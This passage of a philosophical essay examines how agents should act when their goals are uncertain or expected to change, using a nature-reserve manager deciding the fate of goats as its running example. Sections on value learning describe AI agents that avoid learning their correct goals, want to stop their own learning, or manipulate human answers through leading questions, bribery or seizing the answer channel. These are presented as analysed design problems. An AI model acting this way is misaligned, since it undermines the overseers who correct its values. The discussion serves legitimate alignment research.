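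The remaining possibility is to idealize the agent using the procedure she would choose if she were idealized. This is circular, like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote under the best rule. We could require only that the idealized agent approve of the procedure that produced her, but that is too easy to satisfy, because someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips may approve of the brainwashing. Adding more checks leads to a regress. If ten copies of Carlsmith spend a thousand years checking each step of his reasoning, he can still ask why there were not a hundred copies, and who checked the copies' work.

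Carlsmith's last objection concerns passivity. Suppose an agent believes she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then acquires full information. She should now do whatever she would do, but she would try to do what she should. This reasoning is circular, and she can end it only by making a choice. Carlsmith concludes that agents have to create their values in part, at many points during reflection as well as at the end. A friend of his worried that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self, because he is not obliged to follow the values he would come to hold.

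The passivity objection applies best to theories based on what an ideal agent would choose or judge. Carlsmith notes that a theory based on desires may avoid it, since desires can arise without a decision. The fully informed manager might just find that she cares more about the goats. The problems of circularity and indeterminacy would remain, because she might have found the opposite after a different sort of reflection. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how creating a value differs from picking one arbitrarily. He expects a difference because someone who commits herself to a way of life does not stay indifferent, unlike someone who picks between two identical apples.

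### Acting where idealizations agree

A natural response to these problems is to act only on the goals that different idealizations share. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies this idea to humanity as a whole. It proposes that a very powerful AI work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

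Yudkowsky describes three things that could weaken such a wish, which he calls spread, muddle and distance. With spread, small details could lead the extrapolation to many different results. With muddle, a person's extrapolated wishes could conflict with one another. With distance, the result could be so far from the person's present outlook that she could hardly understand it. He wanted the AI to require more agreement for bringing something about than for holding back. He also meant the procedure as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could replace, and said the extrapolation itself should proceed as people would wish. Carlsmith's worry about circularity applies to this last condition.

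Requiring agreement avoids some of the trouble with order-dependence, because the AI does not have to decide which of two conflicting results is correct. But the AI still has to do something when the results conflict, and holding back can do harm. Suppose the manager's fourth option is to do nothing, in which case the goats will eat the rare plants and then starve in the winter. This scores 2 for species and 1 for welfare. One of her reflected selves wants to shoot the goats and the other wants to care for them. If she acts only when they agree, she does nothing, which both of them rank last.

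A better rule is that she should avoid any option that all her acceptable idealizations rank below some other option. This rules out doing nothing, but it doesn't settle whether she should shoot the goats, care for them or limit their births. Carlsmith likewise expects that hardly any of his ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, even if they disagree about much else. How much a person's idealizations agree on depends on which ones count as acceptable. If she accepts one in which she comes to like seeing goats starve, her idealizations no longer all reject doing nothing. But if she excludes it for that reason, she is already using her current values to judge the results of reflection.

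She might do this openly and let her current self choose the procedure. For example, she could use reflection to settle only what she finds unclear, and protect the convictions she is surest of. Carlsmith describes a similar attitude towards an imaginary ghost of himself. The ghost can travel anywhere and see the effects of anything he does, but is not much cleverer than he is, and he trusts it a good deal. If it could modify itself and start a civilization of ghosts, he would trust its advice less as it became harder to understand.

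A reader of Carlsmith's essay denies that deferring to reflection is always safer, because an agent with firm convictions could lose whatever it cares about now. The opposing argument is that if different procedures would converge, an agent that keeps its present convictions misses the right answer, and if they would not, no result is better than any other, so the agent loses nothing by deferring. This argument works better for an agent that hardly knows what it wants. But a cautious procedure that protects an agent's present convictions also carries a risk, since those convictions may be wrong.

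The manager could also accept that there are several right answers. A reader of *Against utilitarianism* compares well-being to baldness. A good account of baldness should leave some heads as borderline cases, and an account of well-being need not rank every pair of lives. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better. On this view, neither shooting the goats nor caring for them would be a mistake by the manager's reflected goals. This is plausible when the results of reflection differ slightly. When they differ as much as hers do, her reflected goals give her little guidance, and she has to choose on some other basis.

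### Could stable goals still be mistaken?

Even if every route led to the same goals and no improvement could change them, those goals might still be wrong. An idealizing subjectivist would deny this, since she holds that goals are correct because they survive the right idealization. But someone who thinks suffering is bad whatever anyone wants would say the manager was mistaken if her reflection left her completely indifferent to animals.

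Philosophers have discussed this question most closely in connection with expressivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes such as approval instead of describing facts. Expressivists need to explain what someone means when she says that one of her own moral judgements might be wrong. As Gamester presents it, Simon Blackburn's answer is that she might change her mind if she had more information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination or coherence.

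The philosopher Andy Egan (2007) pointed out that this answer seems to make me immune to a kind of error that can affect you. On Blackburn's account, to think one of my own judgements mistaken is to think that some improvement would remove it. So if a judgement of mine would survive every improvement, I can't make sense of the idea that it is mistaken. But if I disagree with a judgement of yours that would survive every improvement you could make, I can still think you are wrong. Egan called this "unpardonably smug", a phrase Blackburn had used for people who think themselves free of other people's defects.

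Some philosophers accept part of this result, that no one can coherently believe her most basic moral commitments are mistaken, and they welcome it as a limit on moral scepticism. This may explain why a person can't doubt all her standards at once, since she needs some of them to judge the others, but not why she should be safe from an error that she attributes to other people.

Gamester tries to remove the difference between oneself and others. He argues that where two reasonable outlooks disagree at the most basic level, it may be indeterminate which is correct. I then have no more right to call your stable judgement mistaken than you have to call mine. Likewise, neither of the manager's two possible selves could call the other mistaken, provided both outlooks were reasonable. But a paperclip maximizer's goals may be as stable as anyone's, so stability alone does not make an outlook reasonable.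 And if stable goals can be mistaken, no amount of reflection would reveal the mistake to the agent that holds them, because no improvement it could make would change those goals.

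## Does reflection discover goals or replace them?

An agent might already want what ideal reflection would show that it wants, without yet knowing what that is. Its current and reflected goals would then be the same, so they could not conflict. If the manager of the nature reserve has such a goal, a month of watching goats could teach her what she wants without changing it. Her concern for the number of species would be her best estimate of her own goal, and she would have no more reason to protect it from revision than to protect her estimate of next week's weather.

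### A goal that depends on an unproved conjecture

Miller and colleagues mention an AGI that wants different things depending on whether a mathematical conjecture is true. Suppose it wants thumbtacks if the conjecture is true and paperclips if it is false. While the question is open, it might build machines that can make both. If it then proves the conjecture, it will switch them all to thumbtacks. Its goal is "thumbtacks if true, paperclips if false" both before and after the proof, though someone watching the factory might conclude that the goal had changed. Miller and colleagues see no need for the AGI to change its utility function, except perhaps to free the memory that stores the part about paperclips.

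Unlike Gandhi, who had good reason to avoid the pill, this AGI has no reason to avoid the proof. Goal preservation and learning are compatible here because protecting the whole conditional goal includes protecting the agent's readiness to respond to a proof.

The manager's case has the same structure if her goal is "whatever I would value after ideal reflection". We can check whether she has such a goal by asking how she would react to reliable news of the result. Suppose she learns that reflection would lead her to value animal welfare. If she wants whatever reflection would reveal, she should call off the marksmen without reflecting first. If she wants a large number of species for its own sake, the news is a warning and a reason to keep away from the goats. Most people probably defer to their reflected selves about some things but not others.

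### Averaging over candidate goals

An agent that is unsure of its goal still has to act. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed a method for this called "adaptive utility" (Cyert and DeGroot 1979). London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe it as ordinary statistical inference in which the unknown quantity is a feature of the agent's own values. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, gives the example of a shopper who has eaten many apples but never a banana, and has to buy one or the other for lunch. She considers several utility functions she might have, gives each a probability, and ranks the two fruits by their average utility, weighted by those probabilities. If she smells the banana or asks her friends about it, she updates the probabilities and the averages change.

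Daniel Dewey proposed a similar design for artificial agents in 2011. LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning* quotes his suggestion that designers give an agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each, which depends on everything the agent has done and observed. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses a rule of this kind:

value of *a* = Σ P(*w* given *a*) × [Σ P(*u* is correct, given *w*) × *u*(*w*)].

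The first sum runs over possible worlds *w*, and the second over candidate utility functions *u*. The agent works out how likely each world is if it takes action *a*. It then scores that world by every candidate, giving more weight to the candidates that are more likely to be correct in that world. Armstrong uses "correct" to mean the utility function that the agent's design picks out, for example based on what its programmers tell it. He does not assume that there are moral truths.

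Let *p* be the probability that ideal reflection would lead the reserve manager to value animal welfare, and 1 − *p* the probability that it would confirm her concern for the number of species. Her options then have these values:

- **A, shoot the goats:** 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 10 − 8*p*
- **B, keep and care for the goats:** 4(1 − *p*) + 9*p* = 4 + 5*p*
- **C, limit births:** 7(1 − *p*) + 7*p* = 7

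Shooting is best when *p* is below 0.375, limiting births is best between 0.375 and 0.6, and caring for the goats is best above 0.6. In the middle range she should limit births, even though she knows this is not the best option by either goal, because it is never very bad.

With *p* at 0.5, the calculation is the same as giving equal weight to her current and reflected goals. Houlding points out that in a single decision, an agent with uncertain preferences chooses as it would if its average preferences were its real ones. The two cases differ when the agent can learn between decisions. A manager who is unsure of her goals expects *p* to change and may choose an early action partly for what it will teach her, whereas one who definitely cares about both things equally has nothing to learn about her goals. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, treat such exploration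 as an investment in information.

### How the answer depends on the scales

The thresholds are 0.375 and 0.6 if a point of welfare is worth a point of species. If it is worth *k* points, the manager should switch from shooting to limiting births at *p* = 3/(3 + 5*k*), and from limiting births to caring for the goats at *p* = 3/(3 + 2*k*).

| Worth of a welfare point (*k*) | Shoot the goats if *p* is below | Care for the goats if *p* is above |
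|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

If *p* is 0.2, she should shoot the goats when *k* is 0.1 or 1 and care for them when *k* is 10. But rescaling a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, so neither candidate goal determines which *k* she should use.

The computer scientist Craig Boutilier calls the averaged quantity "expected expected utility" and warns that decisions based on it are sensitive in the same way. As Houlding explains, Boutilier's solution assumes that all the candidate utility functions share the same best outcome and the same worst outcome. One can then choose one number for the best outcome and another for the worst, and use them under every candidate. Houlding objects that candidates often differ on which outcomes are best and worst, as when the shopper may turn out to prefer either fruit. For the manager,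 shooting the goats is the best of her three options under one candidate and the worst under the other.

She could instead rescale each column so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. The thresholds would then be about 0.41 and 0.64. But with this method, an option she would never choose can change her decision. Suppose she could also do nothing, which scores 2 for species and 1 for welfare. The original scores in both columns would then span 8 points, and the thresholds would return to 0.375 and 0.6. So if *p* is 0.39, she should shoot the goats when doing nothing is impossible and limit their births when it is possible, even though doing nothing scores lowest in both columns.

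Houlding's own solution is to ask the agent about combinations of an outcome and a state of mind, such as eating a banana as someone who loves bananas. The manager would imagine limiting births as someone whose real goal is welfare. She would then compare this combination with a gamble between the best combination and the worst, and the odds at which she was indifferent would place it on a common scale. Houlding admits that this is hard because nobody can actually play such a gamble. The manager, for example, can't choose which goal turns out to be hers.

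It is also unclear which goals she should use to answer. If she judges the combinations only by her concern for species, she will give no weight to welfare even if welfare is her real goal. She needs a way of judging them that gives weight to both possible goals, and reflection might change that too. Someone who thinks such comparisons have no right answer can still say that the manager should shoot the goats if she is certain her goal is to protect species, and care for them if she is certain it is welfare. If she is uncertain, she can't apply the averaging rule until she chooses a scale for comparing the two goals.

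### Can she predict what she will learn?

If reflection reveals the manager's goals, she should not be able to predict which way it will change her valuations. London and Mohseni call a version of this requirement the Refinement Reflection Principle. Under this principle, an agent's present valuation of an option should equal the average of the valuations she might have after more careful thought, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

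Suppose *p* is 0.5, so that shooting the goats is worth 6 to the manager now. If she is equally likely to settle on either goal after reflection, shooting will later be worth 10 or 2, and the average is 6, so she passes the test. But suppose she is 90% sure that watching the goats for a month would leave her caring only about welfare. The average later value of shooting is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, well below 6. She should either raise *p* to 0.9 today, if she thinks she would learn the truth about her goals that month, or conclude that watching the goats would distort them.

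The principle extends an older one about belief. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that if you suppose that you will later have confidence *r* in some claim, your present confidence in the claim, on that supposition, should also be *r*:

P(now)[claim, given that P(later)[claim] = *r*] = *r*.

As Briggs (2009) explains in *Distorted Reflection*, someone who follows this reflection principle treats her later self as an expert. If she is certain that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain on Sunday, she should be 70% confident of it now. Van Fraassen defended the principle by arguing that anyone who violates it can be led to accept a series of bets, some now and some later, that together lose her money whatever happens.

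Other philosophers replied with cases in which the later self is not an expert. David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, the principle requires you to be 99% confident already, which is absurd. In William Talbott's example, a person eating spaghetti knows that she will eventually forget the meal and remember only that she had spaghetti about one night in ten. She will then be about 10% confident that she had spaghetti that night, but she shouldn't lower her confidence to 10% while she is eating it.

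Briggs therefore restricts the principle to agents who are certain that they will revise their beliefs as the evidence supports, by their present standards, and that the evidence will be true. Neither the LSQ user nor the spaghetti eater meets these conditions. According to Briggs, the betting argument does not establish the unrestricted principle, because it shows only that a person doubts herself. She can reasonably suspect that her later beliefs will be faulty without having inconsistent beliefs now.

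Briggs recommends that an agent who only partly trusts her later self discount that self's beliefs. For example, you might be 90% sure that a magician, Persi, knows how a fair coin landed, and he is so persuasive that you will believe whatever he reports. If you suppose that you will become certain of heads, you should be 95% confident in heads now, because there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he doesn't know but guesses correctly.

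A drug that predictably changes desires fails the test in the same way as LSQ. Suppose a pill would make the manager care only about animal welfare. She knows she would then value shooting the goats at 2. But the pill would have this effect on anyone, so her decision to take it is no evidence that she cared about welfare all along. She should still value shooting the goats at 6 now, and the gap between the two values shows that she regards the pill as replacing her goal.

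Passing the averaged test isn't enough to show that a change is a discovery. Suppose a second pill has an equal chance of leaving the manager caring only about species or only about welfare. Shooting will later be worth either 10 or 2 to her, which averages to 6, yet the pill reveals nothing. Briggs notes that, similarly, a person who expects to overrate her evidence as often as she underrates it may satisfy the reflection principle for belief by luck. Van Fraassen's conditional form is more demanding, and the second pill fails it. If the manager supposes that the pill will leave her caring only about welfare, she still has no reason to value shooting at 2 now.

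An experience is evidence about her goals only if she would be more likely to have it with one goal than with the other. Suppose *p*, her probability that welfare is her real goal, is 0.3. She thinks the sight of a wounded goat would distress her with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.4 if it isn't, since she might just be squeamish. If the sight distresses her, *p* rises to 0.24/0.52, or about 0.46, and she should limit births. If it doesn't, *p* falls to 0.06/0.48, or 0.125, and she should shoot the goats. The average of these two values of *p*, weighted by their probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, is 0.3. If she thought the sight was equally likely to distress her with either goal, her distress would leave *p* at 0.3.

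The 0.8 and the 0.4 depend on the manager's view of what distress reveals, which she has to hold before she looks at the goat. A prior view of this kind also matters in one of Briggs's cases, where an agnostic is considering a doctorate at a university whose professors all hold that people may choose what to believe. She expects that studying there would make her believe in God. She might think it would ruin her standards of evidence, teach her to notice evidence she had been missing, or do a bit of both. She must adopt the belief in advance only if she is sure that the doctorate would be purely educational. The manager can describe her month with the goats in any of these ways. The test makes her expectations about reflection consistent with her present valuations, but she can't use it to decide which kinds of reflection to trust.

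London and Mohseni limit their principle to changes in which an agent specifies more precisely what she already endorses. They set aside transformative experiences such as parenthood.

### When there is no answer yet

Houlding assumes that the agent's true preferences are fixed in advance, whatever she believes or wishes, and don't change as she learns about them. The shopper can't decide to prefer bananas. This is plausible for fruit, but the shopper's goal is an enjoyable lunch all along, and she is learning only which fruit would achieve it.

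The main field evidence that Houlding reviews is a study in which Erdem and Keane analysed the laundry detergent purchases of 3,000 American households. A model in which people try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them explained the purchases slightly better than one in which they always buy what currently looks best. The households' goal of having clean clothes presumably stayed the same throughout.

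Even with consumer goods, it can be hard to tell whether people have discovered a preference or acquired one. Cyert and DeGroot thought their theory could explain fads, because people may stop buying a product when they change their minds about how much they like it. Houlding thinks fads more likely come from changes in what people actually like. Sales figures alone would probably not show which explanation is right.

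There may be no fact about the manager's real goal before she reflects. Suppose, as before, that she will favour welfare only if she hears the severity argument before the simplicity argument. Then *p* is the probability that she hears the severity argument first, and she can set it to 0 or 1 by choosing what to read. A mathematician can't make a conjecture true by changing the order in which she reads the lemmas. So the conjecture case supports the view that reflection discovers goals only for goals that every acceptable way of reflecting would reach.

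An agent could name a procedure for reflection in advance, such as hearing the arguments in the order in which philosophers published them. There would then be a definite answer to what she would value after following it, and she could be uncertain about that answer in the ordinary way. But she would need some reason to care about the result of that procedure instead of another. She might also be uncertain about some of her values and undecided about others. If every acceptable procedure would lead her to care at least a little about suffering, she can discover that she does. But she may have to decide how much weight to give it, and a probability isn't the right way to represent a decision she hasn't made.

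### An agent that would rather not learn

Even if there is a definite answer, an agent that is uncertain about its goals may avoid finding it out, as Armstrong's paper explains. He imagines an agent that gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which utility function is right.

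Suppose the agent judges its later actions by its present half-and-half values. If it asks, it will end up either baking one cake or causing three deaths, with equal probability. By its present values these are worth 0.5 and 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Under the rule for value uncertainty, the agent avoids this mistake because it scores each future by the utility function that is correct in that future. The cake is worth 1 in the world where cakes matter, and the deaths are worth 3 in the world where deaths matter. Asking is therefore worth 2 on average, so the agent asks.

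The same mistake explains a result by Nate Soares (2015), which Everitt and colleagues report. A realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to stop itself from learning. Suppose that *p* is 0.3 and the manager treats her current estimate as her goal, with a fixed weight of 0.7 on species and 0.3 on welfare. By these weights, shooting the goats scores 7.6 and caring for them scores 5.5, so she will see any reflection that might lead her to care for the goats as a threat. A manager who is instead uncertain between the two goals will score caring for the goats at 9 in the case where welfare turns out to be the right one. She would act the same way today, but she would welcome evidence about what she wants. A designer who wants an agent to keep learning therefore has to build the uncertainty into its initial utility function.

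An agent that uses the right rule can still have a motive to avoid learning. Armstrong next supposes that the agent has worked out that if it asks, the answer will be "cake". Asking would then lead to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, worth 1.5. It again prefers not to ask, which Armstrong compares to plausible deniability. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give something up to hear the same answer. Such an agent may also influence the answers it receives. It could ask people when they are tired, ask them leading questions, bribe them, or take over the channel and send the answers to itself.

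The agent can profit from avoiding the question because its probabilities violate a version of the reflection principle. It knows that it would hear "cake" but still gives cakes and deaths equal probability. Armstrong proposes a condition, "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action should change the average probability that the agent expects to give to any candidate utility function. An agent that meets this condition and knows what it would hear must already believe it, so it gains nothing by not asking.

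This condition is too weak. Suppose the agent will be able to produce either three cakes or one death, or else one cake or three deaths, and will find out which before it acts. While its values are evenly split, it will produce three of whichever is easier, for an expected utility of 1.5. Now a reliable source offers to tell it that whichever is harder to produce is the right one. After hearing this it would produce one of the harder thing, for a utility of 1, so it prefers not to hear. The average probability of each candidate stays at 0.5 throughout, because the news isn't evidence for either cakes or deaths. Armstrong therefore requires the average to stay the same given any fact, such as that cakes are easy to make. An agent that meets this stronger condition has no incentive to avoid or steer its learning, but he doesn't know how to build one in general, and he suspects that the condition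 may be too strict to be useful.

He also offers a cruder remedy, which drops the idea of a correct utility function. When the agent switches from utility function *u* to *v*, its new utility becomes

*v* − (the *v* it expects after the switch) + (the *u* it would have expected without the switch).

The last term compensates the agent for what it loses by giving up *u*, and the middle term cancels what it would gain from having *v*. If the manager expects 10 from shooting the goats under her present goal and 9 from caring for them under the new one, her expected total after the switch is 9 − 9 + 10 = 10, so she has no reason to prevent the change or bring it about. To define the last term, Armstrong assumes a tiny chance that the switch fails permanently.

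An agent built this way accepts new goals but does not treat them as evidence about what it wants now. It has no motive to seek such changes, and it may stop maintaining the machinery that updates its goals. It will also sacrifice anything it will value later for the slightest gain toward its present goal. For example, a manager who worked this way and knew she would start caring about the goats on Tuesday would still burn their winter fodder on Monday if that saved one more rare plant.

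## What should an agent do when it foresees a change of goals?

Reflected goals are hypothetical, but an agent may also know that its goals will actually change, whether or not the change is an improvement. Suppose the reserve manager knows on Monday that by Tuesday she will care only about the welfare of individual animals. When the marksmen come on Tuesday, she will send them away and look after the goats. On Monday, though, she can pay a contractor a fee worth 1 unit to go through with the shooting whatever she says the next day. By her current goals, paying is worth 10 − 1 = 9, while not paying is worth 4 because her later self will keep the goats. By those goals, she should pay any fee below 6.

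### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Dynamic choice theory, which studies series of decisions, distinguishes three ways an agent can handle a change in preferences. A naive chooser adopts the plan she now likes best and assumes she will follow it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and makes the best choice she can now, given that prediction. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out even if she later prefers another. The economist Robert Strotz contrasted naive and sophisticated choosers in the 1950s, and Peter Hammond later developed the contrast. The philosopher Edward McClennen added the resolute chooser.

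If the fee counts as 1 unit on both scales, the manager's results are as follows.

| Chooser | Monday | Tuesday | Score by Monday's goals | Score by Tuesday's goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to shoot, pays nothing | Keeps the goats | 4 | 9 |
| Sophisticated | Pays to lock in the shooting | Cannot stop it | 9 | 1 |
| Resolute | Plans to shoot, pays nothing | Shoots, against her new wishes | 10 | 2 |

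Much of the research concerns preferences that reverse temporarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that people value a reward more as it gets closer, so they can come to prefer a small reward close at hand to a larger one that comes later. Someone may always plan to save for retirement but prefer, each payday, to buy one more small indulgence first. If she foresees this, she might join a scheme that takes savings out of her pay and charges a penalty for withdrawals, or promise a friend that she will save. Odysseus went further. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to resist his attempts to get free, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

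Such foresight may be uncommon. In an experiment on people whose choices were inconsistent over time, *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated* classed most of them as naive or resolute and very few as sophisticated.

Resolute choice gives the manager the best result by Monday's goals, but it is unclear why she should stick to the plan on Tuesday. McClennen and David Gauthier defend resolute choice with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink, so by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. If you foresee this, you probably can't form the intention, whereas someone who sticks to her plans can form it and get the money. McClennen and Gauthier conclude that a rational agent follows whichever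 way of deliberating best serves her concerns, even when it requires an action that doesn't serve them. Other philosophers think it is plainly irrational to drink the toxin.

Even if McClennen and Gauthier are right about the toxin, their argument does not extend easily to the manager. The person in the puzzle wants money and health throughout, and being resolute gets her more of what she wants. But by Tuesday, the manager won't want anything the shooting could give her.

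Michael Bratman's defence of sticking to plans has a similar limit. He asks whether the agent will be glad, once the plan is complete, that she stuck to it. The saver will be glad that she saved, and Odysseus will be glad of the ropes once he has passed the Sirens. But the manager will regret the shooting for as long as she has her new goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside agents who have changed so much that they have no lasting concerns, since inconsistency may be inevitable for them. The manager therefore can't rely on resolve and has to pay if she wants the goats shot.

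### The Russian nobleman

Paying the contractor serves the manager's current goals, but it overrides the person she is about to become. Parfit (1984) examines a similar case in *Reasons and Persons*. A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

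We usually think that a person of sound mind can release someone from a promise made to him. Similarly, a general who orders his troops to attack and to disregard any later order can still call off the attack. There are exceptions when something, such as addiction, clouds a person's judgement. If you ask a friend never to give you cigarettes, she can ignore you when you later beg for one. The middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly, but Parfit suggests that the Russian's wife may still think he cannot release her, because she made her promise to the young man, who in a sense no longer exists.

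This suggestion relies on Parfit's view that a person's survival consists in connections such as memories, intentions and traits of character, which can be stronger or weaker. When these connections are weak enough, we can call the older person a "later self" of the younger one, and Parfit thinks obligations between the two may weaken as well.

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that the same reasoning undermines the document. If a self can commit only itself, the young man cannot sign away land that a different self will inherit. The wife is also about twenty years older, so she may be a later self whom the promise does not bind. If enough of her earlier self remains for the promise to have some force, enough of the young man probably remains in her husband for him to have some power to release her. Beck adds that if the change in the husband is like a death, his wife is now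 a widow, and the document gives a widow no power to revoke it.

If the older man is effectively someone else, the young man has given away another person's inheritance, which wrongs the older man unless the peasants had a better claim to the land. If they are the same person, the older man is more like someone who regrets signing a contract. The young man got to decide alone because he came first, which doesn't show that he was right.

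The manager's later self has a weaker complaint than the Russian's later self does. The reserve does not belong to her, and she loses only control over what happens to the goats. If the shooting wrongs anyone, it probably wrongs the goats. She would have a stronger complaint if her earlier self had left her in debt or tied her to a career she hated.

### Reasoning, age and pressure

Whether the manager should bind herself also depends on why her goals will change. Parfit discusses an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values sex, spontaneity and risk but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. He could treat both sets of values as preferences and make sure he can still have a respectable middle age. Or he could be convinced that his future values are worthless and therefore give them no weight.

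A theory that gives equal weight to all of a person's present and future desires requires him to treat his ideals as mere preferences. A young man who expects to become conservative would have to avoid signing any petition that might embarrass his later self, unless the balance of his present and future desires favoured signing it. Parfit thinks this is indefensible when a desire rests on a judgement about what is worth wanting, because the young man can't give equal weight to desires he now thinks justified and those he now thinks contemptible.

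This seems to conflict with the idea that people grow wiser. Parfit replies that if I expect to grow wiser, and can predict a particular change of mind, I have in effect already changed my mind. Suppose the manager knows that on Tuesday a colleague will show her a sound argument for caring only about animal welfare. She should then start scoring the options by animal welfare today, so locking in the shooting is worth 2 − 1 = 1 and keeping the goats is worth 9. If she expects to reason better but can't predict what she will conclude, she has a reason to leave the decision open.

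If donors pressure her into the change, she has no such reason to defer to it, and paying the contractor looks more like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. Age is harder to classify, because it can bring experience, fatigue or just different tastes. The young Russian thinks his ideals will fade, while his older self may think he has grown up, because each judges the change by the values he has at the time.

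Parfit also considers the sceptical argument that it may be arrogant of me to assume that my present values are more likely to be right than my future ones. If so, it is equally arrogant to assume that my values are more likely to be right than other people's. The argument therefore supports giving weight to everyone who is as likely to be right as I am, rather than an equal compromise among only my own selves.

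Two cases Pettigrew described on Oxford University Press's blog suggest that some later preferences deserve more weight than others. In one, he can buy a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when he is 80. He loves the place now but expects to care little about it by then. If he considered only his present values, he would pay a lot for the pass, which seems a waste of money. In the other, he must write a will that he can't change later, leaving his estate to an effective health charity. He may well move to the political right as he ages, but he abhors the views he would then hold and doesn't want to give them full weight.

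Pettigrew's earlier proposal, in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, explains the difference by dividing utility into three parts:

utility now = objective part now + Σ enduring part at each time + Σ momentary part at each time,

where the sums run from the present to the end of the outcome.

The momentary part covers experiences that a person values only while having them. The 80-year-old would be the one on the rides, so whether to buy the pass depends on his tastes. The objective part covers what the agent believes is good regardless of what anyone prefers. Only his present opinion of it counts, so his present self decides about the will. The enduring part covers things like friendship, which people value as part of their lives even when they aren't experiencing them. For these, the present self and all later selves count.

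Suppose you must decide now whether to accept your dream job, which starts in twenty years and would mean moving away from a friend. You prefer the job now, but by then you will prefer the friendship. The longer you will have that later preference, the stronger the case for turning the job down.

On this proposal, the manager should consider only her present view if she thinks a variety of species is objectively valuable. If she regards her concern for variety as a personal attachment, she should also consider her later attachment to the goats. But her later self might regard animal welfare as objectively valuable, and the proposal gives that opinion no weight.

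### Three solutions that Pettigrew rejects

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew rejects three theories before developing his own. One of these, the Unchanging Utility Solution, denies that an agent's basic values change. It works well for the ice cream example in the first section, where he wants pleasure all week and only the flavour that provides it changes. Pettigrew recalls telling his brother, who hated broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother asked why he would want to, since he would then end up eating it and he hated it. The joke ignores the fact that his brother would no longer hate it by then.

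Parfit and Bricker explain such cases by saying that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Bricker imagines ordering a large dinner and wanting dessert afterwards, but only if he will still want it then. If he will be too full, his present desire gives him no reason to order dessert. Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train and strongly hoping that her plans succeed, though he knows he will soon stop thinking about her. Similarly, the young Russian wants the peasants to have the land even if he later stops wanting this.

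The Unchanging Utility Solution could cover every case by assuming that people always value getting what they prefer at the time. The value of a life would then be the sum of how well each moment satisfies the person's preferences at that moment. Pettigrew thinks this gives the wrong answer for Chinara, who will strongly want to have written a novel during the years she spends writing it, but will lose this desire when she finishes. She never has what she wants at the time, yet it seems rational for her to write the book. He also thinks the solution makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Aneri, who was choosing between police and conservation work, would have to join the police if the job suited her new values even slightly better, however much it changed her.

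The Utility of Utility Solution uses an agent's preferences about her own preferences. If someone prefers not to be a parent but wishes he preferred to be one, then on this solution he should adopt a child. Pettigrew objects that these second-order preferences may change along with the first-order ones. Third-order preferences could decide between them, but those may change too. Like Carlsmith, he also sees no reason why second-order preferences should take priority, since someone who watches reality television but wishes he enjoyed Virginia Woolf could resolve the conflict by dropping the wish.

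In his 2021 review of Pettigrew's book in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, David Strohmaier suggests that readers may want more than three pages on this solution, especially because higher-order utilities reappear late in the book.

The One True Utility Solution assumes that one utility function is objectively correct, and that an agent's values are her estimate of it, averaged over the candidates as in the previous section. If she also satisfies the reflection principle, she can act on her present values, because they already take her expected later opinions into account.

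But many people can predict how their values will change. In Pettigrew's manuscript, Fernando can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He favours this now but knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. He therefore fails the reflection test, and must either revise his opinion today or distrust his later judgement. Pettigrew mainly objects that the solution requires an "extreme and implausible" objectivism, on which there is a single correct way even for Aneri to balance conformity and self-direction.

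### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew's own theory, the Aggregate Utility Solution, treats a person's past, present and future selves like the members of a committee. Each self has a utility function, and the person chooses by a weighted average of them:

value of *a* = Σ P(*s* given *a*) × [*w*₁ × *U*₁(*a* and *s*) + *w*₂ × *U*₂(*a* and *s*) + …].

The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on sum to 1. The probabilities are the person's present ones because those, if defensible, already take her other selves' beliefs into account.

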